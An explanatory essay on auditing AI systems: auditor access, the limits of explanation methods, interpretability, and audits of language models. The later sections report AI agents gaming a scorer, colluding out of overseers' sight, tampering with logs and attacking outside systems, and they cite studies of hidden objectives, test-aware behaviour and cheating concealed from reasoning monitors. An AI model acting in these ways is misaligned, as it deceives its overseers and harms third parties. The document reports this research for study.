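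Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that collectives of users can't guarantee that a model is trustworthy, and that auditors need more access. An auditor who could query the model would not have to wait for suitable applicants. The auditor could check the rule about people in their thirties by submitting 1,000 invented applications from the region, though these would have to resemble real ones.

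### What internals and documents add

Casper and colleagues argue that even unlimited queries aren't enough for a rigorous audit, because queries can reveal faults but can't prove that a model has none. With white-box access, an auditor can examine parts of a system separately, which would help distinguish what the bank's network has learned from the fixed rules around it. The auditor can also check what information the model's internal values contain. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to the user's politics. If the auditor can't tell from its internal values whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against such pandering than sample conversations would be. An auditor could run a similar test for ethnicity on the bank's model. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are still imperfect.

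Documents can show which faults the bank found in its own tests, what it did about them, and whether a problem came from the data or from a deliberate decision. They could also show how the bank arrived at its explanations. If it tried six methods and reported the only one that ranked postcode low, the auditor should see the results from the other five.

Even with access to a model's internals, an auditor can't determine which explanation is correct. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner with the source code and training data could check only whether the bank had applied its method properly and chosen sensible settings. Methods that use a model's internals can also fail badly, as researchers showed when they randomised the weights and the image maps hardly changed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that black-box access avoids some of the risks of stronger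 access and works the same way on any type of model. An auditor can use it to test the effect of a postcode, but needs more access to find out why the model learned to use postcodes.

An auditor can also compute the explanations itself. It would choose the method, the settings and the comparison group before seeing any results, then apply the method to the bank's model. The bank would keep only one of the four choices that Bordt and colleagues list, the choice of model. The auditor would also have to confirm that this is the model in use, for instance by running past applications through it and comparing the results with the bank's log. Some AI companies have begun to allow this kind of work. According to the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, researchers from the company Goodfire will use their company's own tools to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, under an agreement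 signed in November 2026.

### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

A bank that keeps its model secret could still prove something about its explanations. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) combines two cryptographic tools to do this. With a commitment, the bank publishes a code that reveals nothing about the model's weights but matches only those weights, so it can't switch to others later. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it.

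The bank first commits to its weights and either publishes or commits to the settings of the explanation method. Each applicant then receives a decision, a LIME explanation and a proof. The bank and the applicant both contribute a random number to the process that generates LIME's variations, so neither can choose them. If the proof passes the applicant's check, the bank used the committed model and settings and followed the method correctly.

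Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three data sets with 14 to 23 inputs. For small neural networks and standard LIME, the bank needed at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof, and the applicant could check it in about a tenth of a second. The networks had only two layers of 16 units each, and each explanation used 300 variations. LIME also reveals little about a decision when the applicant is so far from the threshold that all her variations get the same result. A version that first finds the nearest case with the opposite decision took almost five minutes per proof. It is unclear how well the system would work with a much larger model.

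The proof lets one applicant check her own explanation without collecting anyone else's, which solves a problem the consumer group could not. But she learns only that the bank ran LIME correctly. LIME's linear model may still fit the bank's model poorly, and the bank may have committed to settings that suit its own interests. The proof also doesn't show that the bank built the model in good faith, which Yadav and colleagues say would require a separate proof of how it was trained. It can't show that the bank acted on the model's output, or that the application contained all the data the bank used. An auditor would have to check both in the bank's records.

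### Secrecy and security

Companies have serious reasons to limit auditors' access. A bank may have spent years on its model, and a developer of advanced AI has more to lose, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen. Casper and colleagues add that an auditor without a copy of the weights might still leak them, because someone could reconstruct the weights from some of the values the model computes.

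Casper and colleagues propose that auditors run their analyses on the company's servers, or develop tests on a mock model and have the company run them on the real one. Auditors who need full access could work at the company's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites, under contracts that penalise leaks. Someone would have to settle disputes over requests the company considered too risky. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

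Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six people from the non-profit evaluator METR access comparable to that of its own staff. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, but it cannot block publication, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Most outsiders get much less. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), external evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

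Security is therefore a good reason to control how an auditor works, but a weak one for refusing access. Companies may also have less respectable motives for refusing. Casper and colleagues point out that deeper access could expose poor performance or careless risk management. They also describe as unsubstantiated Google's 2021 claim to the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

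### AVERI's assurance levels

The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits. The institute's January 2026 report, by Brundage and colleagues, describes what an auditor would need at each of its four levels of assurance and what the auditor could still miss.

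| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model; a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | At least several months | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
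| 3, high | Several years | Full white-box access; authority to examine any process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Auditors at level 1 largely take the company's word, so they would have little basis for rejecting an explanation it supplied. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they were given matches the one in use. They could notice if the company had reported only its favourable results, but they still assume that it isn't actively deceiving them. Only the top two levels are meant for the kind of conflict that Bordt and colleagues describe. From level 3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would pay the auditors, which would remove the incentive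 that Scholl criticises.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers of advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and, only with large investments, level 3 perhaps in early 2027 and level 4 perhaps in late 2027. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. Several contributors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that assess AI companies and would gain from more demand for audits. The levels were not designed for lenders. A bank's loan model is far smaller than an advanced AI system, so giving an auditor full access to it should cost much less.

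Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as standards for financial audits already provide. Under that rule, a bank that supplied its own explanations but would not let the auditor run the model could not expect a clean report.

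## Do explanations help people find faults?

An accurate explanation from an honest company is of little use if the auditor still misses the fault. Researchers have run many experiments on how people use explanations, but the tasks differed. Some participants accepted or rejected one piece of advice, some judged whether a whole model was fit for use, and a few looked for a fault that nobody had described to them. Auditors mostly judge models and search for faults, but the strongest experiment tested how people use explanations of single pieces of advice.

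### Wolves, huskies and snow

In the best-known success for explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a faulty classifier. They trained it to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

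The participants were 27 graduate students with at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers and no explanations. Eight answers were right, and the two wrong ones were for a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which marked the parts of each picture that most influenced the classifier's answer. Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. Afterwards, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the background.

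The students had to judge a whole model, as an auditor would. But no group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look. The fault was also unusually easy to see, since both mistakes pointed to the snow and anyone can recognise snow in a picture. A bank's auditor would have thousands of decisions to look at and might not know which were mistakes.

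Ribeiro and colleagues also asked crowdworkers without machine-learning expertise to choose between two classifiers of texts about religion. The first was the classifier that relied on words such as "Posting", and the second was trained on data from which the researchers had removed many such words. The first was right more often on the original test posts (94% against 89%) but less often on a separate set of websites (57% against 69%). Crowdworkers who saw explanations from both were good at picking the second, whereas anyone going by test accuracy would have picked the first. The crowdworkers' task was easier than auditing a single model, however, because they knew that one of the two was better.

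### Faults that nobody has pointed out

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, came closer to an auditor's work. They asked 54 people from a university mailing list, most of whom had some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling a program that recognises dog breeds. The testers saw photographs, the predicted breeds and maps of the pixels that mattered most. They rated whether the model was ready for sale on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

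Testers rejected a model trained on random labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2, mainly because it named the wrong breeds. Another model had learned to recognise breeds by their backgrounds, such as a highway for pugs. The test photographs had the same backgrounds, so wrong breed names were much less likely to expose this fault. With two kinds of map, this model's median rating was 2, compared with 4 for a sound model. With the third kind, Integrated Gradients, both models had a median rating of 3. Every tester saw a map, so the experiment can't show how many would have become suspicious from the repeated backgrounds alone.

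Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a similar experiment with a comparison group that saw only the predictions. About half of the 200 participants had trained a model before. The researchers warned some participants that the model might rely on a misleading cue and did not warn the others. Participants who got explanations saw one of three kinds: a pixel map, scores for how much the model relied on named concepts, or the training images that had most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median ratings on the same five-point scale.

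| Participants saw | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Pixel map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3. The difference was statistically significant, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so these participants were unsure of the model but did not reject it. Those who saw training images were just as unsure about the sound model. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty one. However, concept scores can only test for concepts that someone has already named.

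The researchers also tested explanations by computer on X-rays of hands. They added a hospital's tag to the images of children who had not reached puberty. Pixel maps usually highlighted the tag when a model relied on it, but they often highlighted it when a model ignored it too. On X-rays without the tag, the maps gave little sign that anything was wrong. An auditor would therefore need images that contain the tag, and would still have to check each suspicion by removing the tag and running the model again.

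*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may reveal cues that users do not already suspect. It proposes a way to score explanation methods on how well they do this. A good score would show that a method's explanations contain the information, but not that a person would notice it.

### Biased advice to clinicians

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran a much larger experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays and judged how likely each of three causes was. They had no help with two of the patients. For six others they saw an AI model's predictions, and a random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps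 showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. For three of the six patients, however, the researchers had made the model's predictions systematically biased, which lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with heatmaps having any effect from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Heatmaps may have helped a little, but they clearly did not restore all the accuracy lost to the biased predictions.

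One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a heatmap from this model that highlights bones instead of lungs. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it despite this obvious sign of a fault. This fits Green's argument that people often cannot provide the oversight that policies expect of them.

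But the clinicians had to diagnose a patient, which was difficult even for those who distrusted the model. An auditor could lay 200 heatmaps side by side and might notice that the model kept highlighting bones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies many outputs and has the system changed. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues is evidence about real-time oversight only. It still matters to auditors, because a hospital may tell them that its staff will catch the model's mistakes by checking the heatmaps, and they should ask for evidence of that.

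Explanations may also add little when the advice is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

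### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have moved from images to decisions about people. In *Credit where credit is due* (2025), the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, tested online whether consumers could tell that a credit decision was wrong. Some decisions rested on incorrect data and others on flawed logic in the algorithm. According to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, listing the data that the algorithm had used made incorrect data harder to spot but helped people challenge flawed logic. The participants were in the position of a refused applicant checking one decision, but an auditor could face the same trade-off.

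In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) used a model that was as discriminatory as they could make it. It predicted that every Black man would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, slightly less than a model that predicted everyone would pass. Each of the 83 crowdworkers judged eight candidates while seeing the model's predictions. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw all of this plus profiles of similar candidates and charts of the candidate's grades. All this information was correct, but it did not show which inputs the model used.

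The group with the most information agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other two groups. In the group with the least, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the groups that saw more. Nobody worked out exactly how the model decided. The researchers had deliberately left out anything that would have exposed the model, such as a ranking of its inputs, so the results aren't evidence against informative explanations. But an auditor could respond in the same way to a bank's dashboard full of true but irrelevant charts.

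People also miss bias when they have no explanation at all. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 260 people reviewed job applicants whom an algorithm had scored. Some saw scores biased by ethnicity, and about 60% of them did not notice the bias, even when the researchers asked about it. People shown biased scores changed more of them than people shown unbiased scores, so some may have reacted to single unfair scores without seeing the pattern.

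*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. In the experiment, 48 non-experts decided whether to grant parole under three conditions: alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a graphic showing how ethnically biased the AI might be. Each participant completed all three, in varying order. With the graphic, their decisions showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias than when they decided alone. Compared with the AI recommendations alone, which the researchers had balanced, the graphic made decisions only marginally fairer. The graphic also told people about the bias directly, and the researchers had produced its figures with a random number generator. The experiment therefore tested whether people act on a warning about bias, not whether they can find the bias themselves, as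 an auditor must.

### What working auditors use and lack

None of these experiments involved professional auditors or compliance staff, and no experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared such people who had explanations with colleagues who had none. The participants that studies call "auditors" are often students. In *WeAudit* (2025), 45 students looked for harms in generative AI over three weeks, and ten industry practitioners reviewed their reports. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) compares how 71 students from one university course tested generative AI with and without AI assistants. Both studies used an open-ended search, which is closer to an audit than rating a few dog pictures, but they tested tools for auditors, not explanations of the model.

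The participants whom Adebayo and colleagues did not warn in 2022 therefore came closest to using explanations to search for an unknown fault. Even they saw only pictures that someone else had chosen, and could not send the model new ones. A better test would give two groups of auditors the same models, the same number of hours and the freedom to run queries, but give explanations to only one group. Some models would have to be sound, so that the researchers could count false alarms as well as faults found.

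In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 audit practitioners at 24 organisations and catalogued 390 audit tools. Only 33 of the tools were for explaining models or their training data. SHAP was the most popular tool for analysing performance on the code-sharing site GitHub, but its users there include developers, so this does not show how many auditors rely on it. Some practitioners doubted the methods behind such tools, including one at a start-up who was "still not convinced of the validity" of some of them. Of the explainability tools, 42% were proprietary, compared with 22% of all tools, and proprietary tools are harder for outsiders to check.

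The practitioners mostly complained about other things. They struggled to get data from companies, and those who collected it themselves risked legal action. One government auditor said 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns in a data set meant. Practitioners also wanted clearer standards. Ojewale and colleagues found only two tools for communicating results. One journalist saw an advantage in working from outside, because a system's outputs are what affect people. The researchers found their interviewees partly through their own contacts, and 22 of the 27 interviews were in North America, so auditors elsewhere may have different problems. But if these complaints are typical, many auditors would gain more from a clean, well-documented data set than from another explanation method.

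### Is the interface to blame?

Shneiderman complained that he had seen few successes with post-hoc explanations and hardly any good interfaces for them. Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues partly agree. In their 2025 review of the research, *Explanation User Interfaces*, they say that designers often treat the presentation of explanations as secondary. Two members of the team work at ISTI-CNR, one of the institutes behind the 2018 survey of explanation methods.

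The way an explanation is displayed can affect whether people find a fault. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) reports a small experiment in which people looked for racial bias in a model that detects hate speech. The explanations marked the words that mattered to the model's prediction. Two versions used the same underlying scores, but one also showed whether each word had counted for or against the prediction. People detected bias better without this extra detail.

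However, a more appealing interface could also lead people to miss more faults. In the bar exam experiment, the crowdworkers who saw the most panels were the most satisfied with the explanation and among the least likely to notice the discrimination. Designers who want to help auditors should therefore measure how many faults people find rather than rely on how satisfied they are.

Training people to interpret explanations may matter as much as designing the explanations well. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating as well as the explanation itself. Auditors could learn this, and they usually have more time than a doctor with a patient waiting, but nobody has shown that trained auditors can reliably use explanations to find faults.

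These experiments support Shneiderman's complaint better than his remedy, because none compared post-hoc explanations with the interfaces he prefers, which let people change the inputs and watch the result. Collier's test at St George's used this method, but he already knew what to change because he had just seen the questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen.

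## Do explanations help audits of large language models?

Collier could test the program at St George's with two entries because it had a short list of inputs and gave a single number. Suppose the bank now adds a chatbot that advises customers on mortgages. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. An auditor wants to know whether the chatbot steers customers towards the loans that earn the bank the most.

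The methods in the 2018 survey by Guidotti and colleagues suit this job poorly. The chatbot's input is whatever the customer types, so it has no fixed list of fields to vary. A method such as SHAP can treat each word as an input, but a 300-word reply to a 2,000-word conversation involves at least 300 predictions. Scoring every earlier word's influence on each prediction would produce more than 600,000 figures. The output is open text, so the auditor cannot measure a surrogate's fidelity by counting how often its outputs match the chatbot's.

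The auditor's question also changes, from why the bank refused a loan applicant to what the chatbot tends to do in conversations nobody has tried, and perhaps whether it has an aim that its developers did not intend. The chatbot need not be conscious to have such an aim. If it promotes fixed-rate loans whether customers ask about interest, insurance or moving house, an auditor can reasonably treat that as an aim.

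Researchers look for such explanations in the network's internal activity and in the text the model writes about its own reasoning. Afroogh and colleagues would give up post-hoc explanations but still accept studying that activity as technical analysis, provided nobody mistakes it for an account of the outside world.

### Finding readable features

As a language model reads, it turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, its activations. A single number in such a list rarely has a single meaning. It might be high for legal documents, for recipes and for Korean text, because the network packs more concepts into its activations than there are numbers to hold them. One common tool for separating the concepts is a sparse autoencoder, a smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. They work in four steps:

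1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and save the activations from one layer.
2. Train the autoencoder to rebuild each saved list by adding up a few patterns from a stock of thousands or millions. These patterns are the features.
3. Collect the passages in which a feature is most active, and label it with what they have in common.
4. Strengthen or suppress the feature while the model writes, and check whether the text changes as the label predicts.

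In its basic form, the training in step 2 minimises

squared rebuilding error + λ × (sum of the strengths of the features used)

where λ sets how heavily the autoencoder pays for using features. Take an activation of only two numbers, (1.2, 1.6), and λ = 0.1. The autoencoder could rebuild it exactly from the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, at a cost of 0.28. It could also use the single pattern (0.6, 0.8) with strength 2, at a cost of 0.2. The penalty favours the single pattern. If that pattern is active mainly in passages about loan fees, researchers may label it "loan fees".

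In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of Anthropic's models. When they strengthened it enough, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million features, and its reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activations. The rest had no label, so an auditor who finds no suspicious feature has searched only part of the network's activity.

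Step 4, changing the feature and watching the output, matters most to an auditor because a label is someone's interpretation of a set of examples and can be plausible but wrong. This step repeats Collier's experiment inside the model.

### A model with a planted objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find an objective that researchers had deliberately trained into a language model. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores answers as a stand-in for human judgement. Marks and colleagues first trained their model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting some of these biases. It went on to exploit others that they had never rewarded it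 for exploiting, which suggested that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it not to reveal this objective when users asked.

Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, knowing nothing about its training. The three teams that could examine the weights and search the training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

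This result supports the general case for access, but it is weaker evidence that internal features help, because the successful teams used sparse autoencoders alongside tests of behaviour and searches of the training data. The training data contained documents that practically described the objective, and a real unintended aim might not be described there. Only one team had an outsider's access, so its failure could also have been due to bad luck or a lack of skill.

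In a follow-up that was not blind, Marks and colleagues examined eight techniques separately. One, which needed no access to the model's internals, was to have the model write the user's side of the conversation. They had trained the model to hide its objective when it wrote as the assistant, but it sometimes revealed the objective in the user's turns.

### Internal tools compared with questions

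A single planted objective can't show which tools work in general, so researchers have built more tests of this kind. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same model to an AI agent that could query it and inspect its features. The agent found the root cause in 13% of attempts, and the rate rose to 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many separate investigations.

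In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's sex, but deny knowing it. In most of their settings, the best way to extract the fact was to write the first few words of the model's answer and let it continue. Tools that examine the model's internals also recovered secrets, but an auditor could often have found them without those tools.

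The largest comparison gave a similar result. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent audited the models with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that used other models to generate varied prompts for the model under audit. Tools that examined the model's internals helped in some cases. But several tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them alone and still did little for the agent, which failed to use them or misread their results. A human auditor might have used them better.

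In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, did better than classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features, especially on requests unlike those in training. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

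However, an auditor can train a probe only for something they already suspect, and they need labelled examples of it. If the auditor of the mortgage chatbot suspects that it favours profitable loans, a probe may be the better tool. Features are more useful when the auditor has no suspicion yet, which is when participants in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments had so much trouble.

Auditors can also use access to a model's internals to investigate whether it behaves better when it recognises a test. Asking the model whether it has noticed is a weak check. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published with the model, describes suppressing internal patterns linked to recognising a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. The researchers could not be sure that they had changed nothing else, but the result gave auditors a reason to distrust good behaviour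 in tests that look artificial.

### What a chain of thought leaves out

Many recent models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which is much easier to read than activations and can contain plain admissions. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating on tests. The review also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also had OpenAI answer a checklist meant to show whether the results could be misleading.

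Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how much a chain of thought omits by putting hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. When adding a hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models in six settings, each with a loophole that earned high scores. The models learned to use the loophole on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

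At a rate of 25%, an auditor learns little from silence. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a hint drove an answer, and that a model never mentions a hint it did not use. If the reasoning does not mention the hint, the chance falls only to

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) = 43%

If the model mentioned such influences 99% of the time, a chain of thought that mentioned none would lower the chance to about 1%. The value of such a chain of thought therefore depends on how often the model mentions the kind of influence in question, which the auditor has to measure.

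The rate seems to depend heavily on the task. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) used hints that were too complicated to exploit without working through them in writing, and the reasoning almost always showed that the model had used them. This is reassuring about elaborate schemes, which take planning, but less so about a small, steady preference for one of the bank's loans.

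Models also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. Some models tended to give the same answer to both questions and justify it with different facts each time. The rate of such contradictions ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These rates are much lower than those for hints, but they cover only one kind of inconsistency.

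A developer can also make the reasoning less informative by accident. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that a monitor caught 95% of a model's cheating when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the model for reasoning that revealed cheating, the model learned to cheat without revealing it. An auditor should therefore ask whether the developer rewarded or penalised the model for the content of its reasoning during training.

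### Can a model account for itself?

An auditor could also ask the chatbot why it recommended a loan. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that the answer would not be an explanation of the model. When a user asks for a reason, the model runs again and predicts text that suits the request. A real account of the first answer would have to draw on the training data, weights or activations that produced it, and Sarkar reasons that a model without access to these cannot reflect them in its account. He proposes the word "exoplanation" for such text, because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe.

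His example of the danger is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it answered that they were.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that the model's own explanation did not match its computation. One internal path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it described adding the units and carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

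However, Sarkar's claim that a true self-explanation is impossible in theory goes too far. When a model continues a conversation, its later words can draw on the activations for the earlier text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best models detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This is evidence that models have some access to their own workings, but an auditor could not rely on self-reports that are right so rarely.

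The argument is also weaker for a chain of thought. The model generates the chain before the answer and takes it as input when answering, so the reasoning can be part of what causes the answer. The chain may still leave out other causes, as the experiments with hints showed.

Sarkar suggests that a chatbot should state that it cannot explain its own behaviour and then offer arguments for and against its answer, to help the user think. He does not want to ban self-explanations, but he contrasts them with LIME and SHAP, which are at least based on the model's actual behaviour. An auditor can still test a self-explanation like any other. If the chatbot writes that it recommended a fixed rate because the customer has children, the auditor can remove any mention of the children, run the conversation again and see whether the recommendation changes.

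### OpenAI's agents

Investigators faced these problems in practice in summer 2026, when AI agents broke into outside computer systems during security tests. The Decoder reported that in July METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the "motives" behind the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. METR's proposal is close to the retrospective analysis that Shneiderman wanted flight recorders to support.

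METR and the non-profit Redwood Research soon had a chance to try it on an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that over a week in July, about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they developed a way to cheat on their test, then spent days working together to make the automated scorer accept the results.

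The investigators inferred the motive from the agents' messages, actions and written reasoning. The agents seemed mainly concerned with how the scorer worked and whether it would reject a result obtained by cheating. Getting the test answers was the more obvious motive, but the agents already had a way to produce answers. They only rarely seemed to be trying to escape human notice. An outcome test would have recorded the attack but not the motive, which affects the remedy because hiding the answers better would have done little to stop agents preoccupied with the scorer.

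The agents had also interfered with the evidence. Greenblatt describes attempts to tamper with logs, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were false. Auditors of AI agents need a separate record that the agents cannot edit, just as an aircraft cannot edit its flight recorder. Without one, auditors may explain behaviour that never happened.

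The investigation had other limits. The team worked at OpenAI for six days, including two return visits to fill gaps in the data, and mostly covered one week of activity. They could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it, so they could not test whether changing a message would have changed what the agents did. The board held more than 70,000 messages, so they had to use other OpenAI models to read much of the material. The investigators called one of the resulting analyses misleading because it described an agent's deceptive act too mildly. Their account of the motive is a careful reading of the records, and nobody has confirmed it by experiment.

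### Anthropic's withdrawn explanation

Anthropic could run such experiments on its own models. In September 2026 it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems. The prompts described a simulated exercise without internet access, but a misconfiguration in the tests let the models reach the internet.

Anthropic's first explanation, in July, was that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. The company based this on the models' chain of thought, where they repeatedly called the internet a simulation. In September it withdrew the explanation, writing that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". By then its researchers had used four methods and acknowledged a weakness in each.

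| Method | What the researchers did | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning | Compared the chain of thought with the actions | Models do not write down everything that affects them |
| Follow-up questions | Stopped the transcript at some point and asked the model about its situation | The answers depended on the wording |
| Replays | Edited the transcript and ran the model again from there | The edited situation is never quite the original one |
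| Internal tools | Turned activations into words or short descriptions | The tools can make things up and are hard to interpret |

The most worrying incident involved Claude Mythos 5. The researchers took each result the model had received during the incident and showed it, without context, to fresh copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of these results as signs of a real system. The model had clearly done so in its original reasoning for 1% of actions. It could therefore recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently during its task.

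The model's answers to follow-up questions changed in ways that the evidence did not justify. When asked soon after it settled on its harmful plan, it admitted possible real-world effects in up to 88% of answers. When asked later in the transcript, it did so in close to zero, although there were stronger signs by then that the situation was real. It also admitted possible harm about twice as often (27% against 13%) when the question promised that the people running the test would not see the reply.

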